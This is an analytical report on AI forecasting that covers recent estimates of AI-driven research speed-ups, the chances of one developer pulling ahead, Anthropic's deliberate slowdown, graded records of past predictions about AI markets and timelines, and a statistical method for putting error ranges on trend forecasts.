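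Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so the forecasters give each one a range of values. The computer draws a value from each range, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives a probability for each date. Members of the group use different ranges, so their forecasts differ.

Their main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which arrives when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, even the member who expected it soonest, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

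METR's assessment changed that within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to imply that AI had sped up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. (If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, the result is 1.72.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 at under 4%. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now thought that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

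They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on the automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
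| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the feedback | Some time in 2027 |
| Runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree, but they are less independent than they seem because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if its index overstates recent progress, several of the dates are too early.

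The February date may also be unreliable because of how the forecasters produced it. They kept their old assumptions and discarded every run that didn't match METR's finding. Those assumptions had made the finding very unlikely, so few runs remained, and those had unusual combinations of values. If the model's structure was wrong, the runs that happened to match in November may predict 2027 poorly. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

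A surprise like this can mean that either the forecast or the measurement was bad. Suppose someone trusted the 4%, and thought METR was ten times more likely to report such a result if the speed-up really was at least 1.7 than if it was smaller. That person should have raised the probability to only about 29% (0.04 × 10 = 0.4, and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.96) ≈ 0.29). The forecasters raised their probability much further, so they must have trusted METR more than that or their own model less. Either is defensible. METR saw data that no outside forecaster had, and its own staff hadn't expected the result. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose forecast Mowshowitz cites, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

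Expectations have changed a lot in a short time. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* said that if recent trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade.

### Whether rivals would be left behind

Faster progress doesn't by itself produce a monopoly. If several developers accelerate together, buyers will still have a choice of similar models, and prices can still fall. Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that one developer will break away, though they leave the full case to a longer paper. They say that a breakaway would have no historical precedent, that knowledge spreads rapidly in the industry, and that developers have pursued the major methods at nearly the same time, including larger models, longer reasoning at the time of use and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

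The record of lockstep is good evidence of how quickly ideas have spread so far. But it comes mostly from a period when AI did little of the research, and the two-firm example shows that developers could remain in lockstep, three months apart, while the gap between their models grew. Secrecy could also increase, because human researchers take what they know to new employers, whereas an AI that discovers a method stays with its developer unless someone steals or publishes the model. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it already believes it knows things that would help its rivals.

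Some of the people who expect the fastest progress doubt that a leader could keep its methods to itself. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training methods and perhaps the weights. A thief would still need enough chips to use them. On this view, computing power would matter more than ideas, and a leader would struggle to pull away from companies that already own a lot of it, such as Google.

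The lack of a precedent is a reason to start from a low probability, but it doesn't settle the question, because no earlier technology did a large share of the research on its own successor. Evidence about what could slow a leader down should count for more. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement too. A year of faster progress is also a short time for diminishing returns to show up, particularly if computing power was growing as well.

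Narayanan and Kapur's practical argument holds even if they are wrong about the odds of a breakaway. Many investors and policymakers don't want to bet on one and need a plan in case it doesn't happen. That is a good reason to analyse a competitive market, but not to treat a breakaway as impossible. An investor who put the chance at 10% would still have to ask which company would lead and whether it would keep selling its best model. A developer whose AI was far ahead might earn more by using it for its own research and products than by renting it to competitors.

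Public comparisons show no leader pulling away so far. In early December, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed model on sale. But these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and few outsiders have access to the internal data that would show a widening lead.

### Slowing down on purpose

Forecasts of research feedback usually assume that developers go as fast as they can. Anthropic has a policy that sets a threshold for dangerously fast progress. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

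A threshold at exactly a twofold speedup is awkward when the estimates run from 1.3 to 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

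On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

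The delay will probably have little effect on the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, put the median postponement of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and researchers can presumably use what they learn to improve the delayed training run.

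Amodei also proposed a legal restriction that, as Huxiu describes it, would make developers wait 60–90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop its successor. This would limit research feedback much more directly than a late start to training does. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals did not would give up about all of a three-month lead.

The two-firm example gives an upper limit on that loss. Suppose the leader is six months from *T*, three months ahead of the follower and 1.5 times as capable. If the leader stops all progress for two months and the follower doesn't, its advantage falls to 1.17 (7/6). If both stop, the advantage stays at 1.5. A leader therefore has much more reason to accept a rule that binds everyone than to stop alone, and a follower has some reason to hope the leader stops alone. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed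 by an international agreement, which would avoid this problem if governments could enforce it.

The forecasters set aside the chance of a slowdown, so anyone using the 2027 forecasts has to account for it. Suppose the superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and there is a 25% chance of a pause long enough to delay it until 2028 or later. The overall probability for 2027 is then 45% (0.75 × 0.6). Faster progress may make a pause more likely by alarming governments and developers, so evidence that raises the 60% figure can also raise the 25% figure.

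## How past forecasts fared

By the spring of 2023, people were already forecasting both thin margins and a leader that rivals could not catch. Some of these forecasts can now be checked, but a few have deadlines that have not arrived, and others are too vague to be proved wrong.

### Opposite claims in 2023

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, wrote the leaked Google document that made the case for commoditisation. Fortune (2023) reported that it circulated inside the company in early April 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and added that they disagreed with it. (A moat is investors' slang for lasting protection against competitors.)

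Sernau cited what hobbyists had achieved in the weeks after Meta's LLaMA model leaked. A technique called LoRA let them adapt a model for about $100 by training a small set of extra parameters. Researchers at Berkeley had built a small model, Koala, and asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's. More than half the time, people preferred Koala or had no preference.

Sernau concluded that open models would "eventually eclipse" those of Google and OpenAI unless the two companies changed their stance. Nobody can grade that forecast, because it has no deadline and OpenAI did partly change its stance. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) reported his admission in February, and OpenAI published two open-weight models that August. Sernau was right that open models were catching up faster. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, later found that open models matched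 the first closed model of each new generation in half the time they had taken in the generation before.

Sernau's more specific claims did worse. He thought customers would not pay for a restricted model once free ones were comparable, but closed models took nearly three-quarters of the money on OpenRouter in late 2026. He could reply that open models never became quite comparable. He also expected small models, which people can improve quickly, to beat giant ones in the long run, but Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as the 13-billion-parameter models he admired. He called Meta "the one clear winner" because so many people were building on LLaMA. Two years later, *AI breakthroughs spur race for superintelligence* (2025) listed Llama among the year's setbacks, and by December 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese.

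At about the same time, Anthropic, then seeking a valuation of $4.1bn, was telling investors the opposite. It predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) describes the presentation containing this prediction, which TechCrunch obtained.

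Those later cycles have barely begun, so it is too early to judge the prediction, but events so far count against it. OpenAI held the record on Epoch AI's index for most of 2025 and Anthropic took it in June 2026, so the lead changed during the period that Anthropic had expected to be decisive. According to the presentation, Anthropic also planned to use about 10²⁵ calculations to train its next big model. DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4 in December 2024 with roughly a third as many. The prediction will look much better if research feedback lets one developer pull far ahead in 2027 or 2028.

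In June 2023, the venture capitalist Rajan Anandan asked Sam Altman how a small Indian team with $10m might build a substantial AI model (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but told Indian founders to try anyway (Zee News). People now often repeat this, his best-known remark on the subject, as the broader claim that nobody could compete with OpenAI, which would be plainly wrong.

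DeepSeek does not refute the narrower claim. Its $5.6m figure covers the computing for one training run and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips. In a talk covered by Nolan (2025) in *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans put the cost of building DeepSeek's model at around $1.6bn. According to Storyboard18, Altman said in February 2025 that people had perhaps taken the remark out of context. He still thought staying at the frontier was expensive, but said that distillation had made small reasoning models "doable".

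### Revenue, chips and the DeepSeek shock

In his long essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) expected open models to fall behind. He argued that the leading laboratories made almost all the important advances and had stopped publishing them, which would lead to "far more divergence" between closed and open models within a couple of years. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes this passage and criticizes forecasters for continuing to treat open models as a side issue.

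The gap did grow between the release of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a month after the essay, and that of Kimi K3 two years later. It widened by about three and a half weeks on Artificial Analysis's index and by at least three months on Epoch AI's. Both increases fell far short of the dramatic change he expected, and by then open-weight models accounted for most of the tokens on OpenRouter.

Aschenbrenner also forecast that AI revenue would reach an annualised $100bn by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?*, written about three months before the deadline, put the best available figure at $60bn and counted the forecast as a miss. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an AI-assisted record of public forecasts, marked it as confirmed based on the total revenue of the three largest cloud companies, which was more than $270bn. Much of that revenue comes from storage, databases and other services that have little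 to do with AI, so the total can't confirm the forecast. By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue of nearly $140bn. On that count the forecast was at worst a few months late, but no single model developer had reached $100bn.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, started from costs and estimated the revenue needed to justify them. In September 2023 he took Nvidia's annual chip sales, then about $50bn, and doubled them to cover the rest of the data centre. He doubled them again so that the companies renting the computing power could earn a 50% margin, which brought the total to $200bn. In June 2024, with chip sales approaching $150bn, the same calculation gave $600bn. He allowed for about $100bn of actual revenue, leaving a shortfall that Longterm Wiki still lists as more than $500bn.

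Cahn's calculation compares the revenue needed over the chips' whole life with revenue in a single year, so it overstates the gap. According to the AI Prophecy Index, the largest cloud and internet companies spent about $224bn in 2024 and $413bn in 2025, and planned to spend more than $700bn in 2026. These figures already include buildings and power, so they only need to be doubled for margin. Spread over five years to correct the comparison, the three years' investment would require about $535bn of revenue a year. That is still nearly four times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn, though Google, Microsoft and Meta also earn AI revenue. In *AI in 2026*, Cahn (2025) again found revenue in the tens of billions against investment in the trillions. He was right about the shortfall, but he made no forecast of when or how it would end that could be graded.

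*DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reported DeepSeek's claim to have rivalled OpenAI's o1 model at far lower cost and with far fewer Nvidia chips. According to Fortune (2025), this upset the belief that building a leading model required huge numbers of engineers and chips. Nvidia lost almost $600bn of market value in one day in January 2025, which NDTV (2025) called the biggest one-day loss for any stock.

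Investors who sold because they expected cheap models to reduce demand for chips were wrong. Spending on data centres nearly doubled that year, and according to Epoch AI, AI capital spending was later approaching $1 trillion. Altman had predicted this a week after the crash, saying that people would use cheaper AI for many more things. But a share price reflects many possible outcomes. Nvidia's fall of about 17% would make sense if investors had suddenly seen a one-in-three chance that the company was worth half as much, and the later growth in spending does not show that this estimate was unreasonable.

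In a May 2025 talk, Evans revived the commodity argument, saying that models were becoming interchangeable, low-cost infrastructure and that developers' only protection was access to capital. The claim about capital has held up fairly well, since Meta and SpaceX have both kept competing by spending heavily. But Anthropic's gross margin of 85% seems inconsistent with models being low-cost infrastructure. Evans also wrote that the developers had no real products and had found a market only in coding and marketing. Coding turned out to be a large exception, as Anthropic's Claude Code alone was bringing in over $500m a year by September 2025.

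Interconnects has now made the opposite case more precisely, forecasting that the frontier developers will form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, with OpenAI and Anthropic each worth $2–10 trillion in five to ten years. Within months, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, close to the bottom of that range, but the forecast is for the 2030s.

| Claim | Date | Verdict in December 2026 |
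|---|---|---|
| Open models will eventually eclipse closed ones (Sernau) | April 2023 | Too vague to grade |
| Customers won't pay for closed models when free ones are comparable (Sernau) | April 2023 | Wrong so far at the frontier |
| Meta is the clear winner (Sernau) | April 2023 | Wrong |
| Nobody will catch the leaders of 2025–26 (Anthropic) | April 2023 | Too early, with the evidence so far against it |
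| A team with $10m can't compete in training foundation models (Altman) | June 2023 | DeepSeek does not refute it |
| Revenue falls far short of what data centres cost (Cahn) | 2023–24 | True as a description, too vague as a forecast |
| Open models will fall much further behind (Aschenbrenner) | June 2024 | Mostly wrong |
| AI revenue will reach $100bn a year by mid-2026 (Aschenbrenner) | June 2024 | Close for the leading developers combined, wrong for any one of them |
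| Cheap models will reduce demand for chips (investors) | January 2025 | Wrong |
| Models are becoming low-cost commodities (Evans) | May 2025 | Too early |

Only one of the ten forecasts included both an amount and a date, and people still disagreed about what to count. Several of the forecasters also had something to gain from being believed. Anthropic was raising money, Altman was discouraging competitors, and Sernau wanted Google to publish more of its models. These motives help explain their confident wording, though they don't make the forecasts wrong.

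### 421 forecasters and one year

Surveys avoid some of these problems by fixing the question, the deadline and the source of the answer in advance. AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, invited people around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 participants came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. The group was unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

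The organisers resolved the questions using published scores and company figures. They concluded that the median forecasts were mostly right about benchmarks, though that depends partly on how one measures the error. The last column below shows the median participant's expected improvement as a percentage of the actual improvement, so 100% is a perfect forecast and a lower figure means progress was faster than expected.

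| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
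| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

By this measure, two of the five benchmark forecasts were excellent and the other three were much less accurate. The Cybench forecast missed by almost as much as the revenue forecast, even though a percentage score can't exceed 100, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, and revenue has no such limit. The overshoot on SWE-bench Verified is partly an artefact, because some people answered before the organisers raised the starting score from 55% to 71.7% to include OpenAI's new o3 model. Measured from 55%, the expected gain was 127% of the actual gain.

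The participants' written reasons explain some of the errors. On Cybench, many ignored the existing trend and reasoned that the test was hard. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. A few forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, the average of the highest possible scores on its tasks, which suggests that the participants who made them had not looked up how the test worked.

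The forecasts missed most strikingly on revenue, for two reasons. The survey's starting point of $4.7bn used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total by the end of the year was about $6.4bn. The median forecast of $16bn was 3.4 times the stated starting point. Applying the same multiple to $6.4bn gives about $22bn, so the outdated figure accounts for nearly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, as many participants extrapolated growth of two or three times a year and revenue grew nearly fivefold.

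The survey also asked about OpenAI's risk ratings for its models. Participants gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which it did. They had expected models to struggle to invent new threats and overlooked how much a model might help a non-expert with known ones. They gave a 40% chance of a similar rise in the persuasion category, but this forecast could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

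### AI 2027 against events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its own research during 2027. In February 2026 the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the first months of the story with actual events. It calculated a pace for each numerical prediction. If the story has something happening in six months and it takes twelve, events are moving at 50% of the predicted pace.

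Overall they put the pace at roughly 65%, but that figure depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They averaged within categories first because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of progress than capabilities. That preference is reasonable, and it wasn't a way of flattering themselves, since it produced the lower grade.

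Other grades depended on equally small choices. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 104% of the pace in the AI Futures Project's own model, but at only 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. The forecast of AI's effect on research speed did very badly. After a METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, the project lowered its estimate of the effect at the start of the story. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained to a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was then about where it had originally placed early 2025, although AI had become more useful in between. By November, METR's work at Anthropic implied that the speed-up had arrived five months ahead of the story.

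The financial forecasts had mixed results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20bn at the end of 2025, against $18bn in the story. Its valuation reached $500bn in October, four months later than in the story. A few months later, Second Thoughts published a comment from the project saying that valuations were roughly back on trend. Private companies' valuations change mainly when they raise money, so the forecast's apparent accuracy depends on whether a funding round has just closed. For 2026, the story predicted that the leading company would reach $55bn in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Anthropic passed the revenue figure in the third quarter but went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

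AI 2027 was wrong in the forecast that bears most on competition, the size of the leading company's lead. It placed the rivals of OpenBrain, its fictional leader, three to nine months behind, but its authors later found the leading American companies within zero to two months of one another. A reader objected that they had not said which company was ahead, and that different companies led in different skills. Either way, the lead was much smaller than the one that lets OpenBrain dominate in the story. The forecast for China was more accurate. It placed China's best models about six months behind, and in August the authors cited an estimate of about seven months.

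That comparison appeared in a second round of grading, in which the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% for its calculations. The rise from 65% does not necessarily mean progress had sped up, because the group had also changed its grading. It had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%, and had begun to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. The group listed two clear failures: the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, although it does so in the story, and a survey of public concern about AI had barely moved.

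A grade of 65% or 75% measures the story in *AI 2027*, not its authors' expectations. Eli Lifland, a co-author, expected a superhuman coder in 2030 when the model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028. Someone who read the story as a central forecast would have found events slow, but they moved faster than Lifland had expected.

### The State of AI Report's scorecard

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, the report grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a one-line reason. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 graded predictions. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. The latest batch did worst on full hits, with two out of ten.

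A few of the hits look generous when the reasons given for them are checked against the predictions' wording. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which contains the scorecard, counts the prediction of the first 10-trillion-parameter model as a hit because Microsoft had demonstrated that it could train one of that size. It also counts a prediction that small image models would match the best one with a tenth of the parameters, although the model it cites was less accurate and had about a fifth. The report says that its predictions are never edited after publication, but the scorecard notes that the 2024 edition broadened a prediction about a company acquiring a chip-maker to "acquires or builds" and then graded it as a hit. Downgrading all three to partials would reduce the rate of full hits from 48% to 43%, so lenient grading doesn't change the overall picture much.

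The 48% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how likely the events were, because a forecaster who predicts that nothing unusual will happen can be right nearly every time. The authors say they deliberately choose unlikely events, but they don't give probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 48% is better than they should have expected.

The forecasters describe themselves as better at predicting what companies will do than what governments and dealmakers will do. In the first 59 predictions, with half credit for partial hits, industry predictions scored 75%, while geopolitics and investment each scored 38% on only four predictions. Adding the ten newest predictions narrows the gap, with industry at 68%, geopolitics at 43% and investment still at 38%. Industry then has 7 full hits out of 11, and the other two categories combined have 3 out of 11. If all 22 predictions had been equally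 hard, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in industry's favour about one time in ten. The categories are also loose, since the forecasters counted a failed forecast about investment in humanoid robots under industry.

Other forecasters' records show the same pattern, which makes it more believable. The AI Digest participants and the AI Futures Project both overestimated public concern, and the project expected too much of the Chinese government. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) rates Aschenbrenner higher on computing and energy than on politics. But these forecasters share many ideas and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated groups would be.

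Some of the report's correct predictions were directly about competition. Its 2024 edition predicted that an open alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning tests. DeepSeek's R1 did so within months, and its release took $600bn off Nvidia's value. The same edition also correctly predicted that challengers would fail to dent Nvidia's position.

### Timing, size and the wrong company

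A good share of the report's misses were predictions made too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip-makers would become part of the American trade war with China, and by 2022 chips were central to that war. In 2021 it predicted that Anthropic would establish itself as a third major force in AI research, and a year later it graded that as a miss. It also expected one of five named chip start-ups to be bought by 2022, but SoftBank bought one of them, Graphcore, in 2024. In 2023 it expected someone to spend more than $1bn training a single model, a prediction it says events later overtook.

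Counting those four as hits would raise the rate of full hits to 54%. But a longer deadline makes almost any prediction more likely to come true, so the extra hits would be weaker evidence of forecasting skill. An investor who had acted on the forecast about chip start-ups would have waited two years longer than predicted for the sale.

Forecasts can also underestimate the pace of progress, as the AI Digest participants did with hacking skills and Cahn did more generally. In December 2025 Cahn wrote that the consensus had moved powerful general AI into the 2030s at the earliest and that 2026 would be a year of delays. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved its own dates up to 2027. Cahn correctly predicted, however, that AI use would keep growing quickly whatever happened to the timelines.

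An error about the size of revenue can often be restated as an error about timing. The three companies in the AI Digest survey multiplied their revenue by about 4.75 during 2025, which at a steady rate means doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, they would have passed the $16bn that the median participant expected for December at about the end of July, so the forecast was too low by nearly half, or five months late. Similarly, a grader found revenue $40bn short of Aschenbrenner's $100bn about three months before his deadline. Growing from $60bn to $100bn at the 2025 rate takes about four months, so revenue would reach his figure about a month late.

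These errors have no consistent direction. The survey's median was far too low, *AI 2027* was slightly low for OpenAI, and Aschenbrenner was somewhat high. People with inside information did no better. Metatrends' *Tracking the Singularity* (2026) reported that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and got 80-fold growth in the first quarter of 2026. The 80-fold figure must be an annual rate, because the company's annualised revenue roughly tripled from $9bn at the end of 2025 to $30bn in April, and revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year. Two quarters later, quarterly growth had slowed to 47%. A forecaster who extended either quarter's growth for a year would have been badly wrong.

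Investors lose the most money when they predict the right trend but the wrong company, because they have to buy shares in particular companies. Sernau correctly predicted that open models would close most of the gap, but he expected hobbyists and Meta to do it. The *State of AI Report* expected Apple's research to drive the growth of AI that runs on phones and laptops. The report still considers its prediction of the trend correct, but Apple's research contributed little to it.

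*AI 2027* avoided the risk of picking the wrong company by inventing one, OpenBrain. That was sensible in a story about the pace of progress, but it makes the forecast easier to satisfy. In early 2026 its authors compared OpenBrain's revenue with OpenAI's, but by the third quarter Anthropic was the natural comparison. A prediction that the largest of several companies will reach $55bn in revenue is more likely to come true than the same prediction about one of them, since any of them can fulfil it. It also doesn't help readers decide which company to back.

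### Which forecasts people remember

Famous forecasts are a poor sample for judging how well people predict AI. Altman's remark in India drew comment in 2023 and spread again in January 2025 because DeepSeek had made it look foolish. The entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand posted the clip that month and called it "pretty hilarious in retrospect". If no cheap rival had appeared, few people would have looked it up. The Google memo became famous before anyone could check it, and people have quoted its title ever since, usually without its claims about small models and Meta.

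In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote a blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says that someone who missed the date could mistake the post for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it, and the post is one reason *AI 2027* had so many readers.

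Some people will get records like that by luck. If 1,000 people each make ten forecasts by tossing a coin, about 11 of them will get at least nine right. Those 11 will impress anyone who reads only their forecasts, but their next ten will be no better than anybody else's. The fairest test of celebrated forecasters is therefore how accurate their predictions are after they become known. Kokotajlo passes reasonably well, since events moved at two-thirds to nine-tenths of the pace in *AI 2027* and mostly in the direction it described. But *AI 2027* is only one story, and many of its predictions depend on one another.

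The AI Digest survey offers a little evidence that forecasting skill lasts. Ajeya Cotra, already known for her AI forecasts, came third out of 421, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting competitions, came 14th. But Epoch AI chose them as examples of participants with strong credentials, and it may have left out others with similar credentials who did badly. Comparing every participant's earlier record with their rank in the survey would test this better.

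Selection also affects which predictions people grade. Graders prefer claims with numbers, so the two rounds of grading for *AI 2027* produced precise figures for revenue and benchmark scores, and short comments such as "seems correct" for much of the rest. Its authors acknowledged that some of the statements they marked as accurate were already true when they published the story. The claims that matter most to an investor or a government, such as whether one developer will dominate, tend to be the hardest to quantify. The *State of AI Report*'s scorecard is more useful than any collection of famous remarks in that it lists failures along with successes, including the prediction that a real-time AI-generated video game would be the most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch.

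## How to measure a forecast's uncertainty and skill

Famous forecasts about AI rarely come with a range or a probability, so readers can't tell how confident the forecaster was or whether that confidence was justified. Forecasts that extend a past trend are the simplest to put a range on.

### How error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such a forecast should be. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. In each period, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the trend, plus a random shock of typical size σ. A shock of 0.15 raises the cost by about 16%, and a shock of −0.15 lowers it by about 14%. The shocks are permanent because each change starts from the previous period's cost.

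Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend from the past *m* periods and extends it τ periods ahead. The variance of the error, meaning its average squared size, is then about:

- σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. Each period adds a new one, so this part of the variance grows in proportion to τ, even for someone who knows the trend exactly. The τ²/*m* comes from not knowing the trend exactly. Averaging *m* past changes leaves an error in the trend with a variance of σ²/*m*. That error repeats in every future period, so after τ periods the total error is τ times as large and its variance is multiplied by τ². Uncertainty about the trend therefore matters little at first, but it contributes as much as the shocks when the forecast reaches as far ahead as its data go back (τ = *m*), and more beyond that.

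The OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80% in the nine quarters to April 2026. An 80% fall is a change of –1.61 in log price, or –0.179 a quarter. Eight more quarters at that rate would change the log price by –1.43, leaving the price at 24% of today's. If quarterly changes in log price have a standard deviation of 0.15, the forecast's variance is 0.15² × (8 + 64/9) = 0.34, and its standard deviation is 0.58. A 95% range of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the central forecast runs from about 8% to 75% of today's price, so a company that budgeted for a 75% fall might see a fall of only 25%.

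| Quarters ahead | τ | τ²/*m* | Central price, as a share of today's | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 84% | 61–114% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8 | 49% | 24–99% |
| 8 | 8 | 7.1 | 24% | 8–75% |
| 16 | 16 | 28.4 | 6% | 0.8–41% |

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. Starting from past years, they estimated each technology's trend from the previous five annual changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A likely reason is that a big price change tends to be followed by another in the same direction, so the shocks add up faster than independent ones would. A version of the formula that allows for this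 matched the record well.

The test probably makes the method look a little more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones those would be. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), applied the same test to forecasts that predict cost from the total amount produced. It assumed that the forecaster already knew future production, which nobody does in practice.

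The value of 0.15 for σ is also an assumption, and probably a low one. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship, which imply a σ of 0.20–0.28 a quarter for a price that falls as fast as the OECD's index. Estimating σ from only nine quarters adds further uncertainty. Each of these changes, made separately, widens the eight-quarter range:

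| Assumption | 95% range |
|---|---|
| σ is known to be 0.15 and shocks are independent | 8–75% |
| σ of 0.15 is an estimate from the same nine quarters | 6–92% |
| σ is 0.20 | 5–110% |
| σ is 0.15 and shocks are correlated as in the historical tests | 5–108% |

So even a steep and steady past decline is compatible with prices being no lower in two years' time.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula allows for error in estimating a steady trend, but not for a change in the trend. In the example, if the rate of decline halved tomorrow, the price after eight quarters would be 49% of today's, well inside the original range. If the decline stopped, the price would be outside that range.

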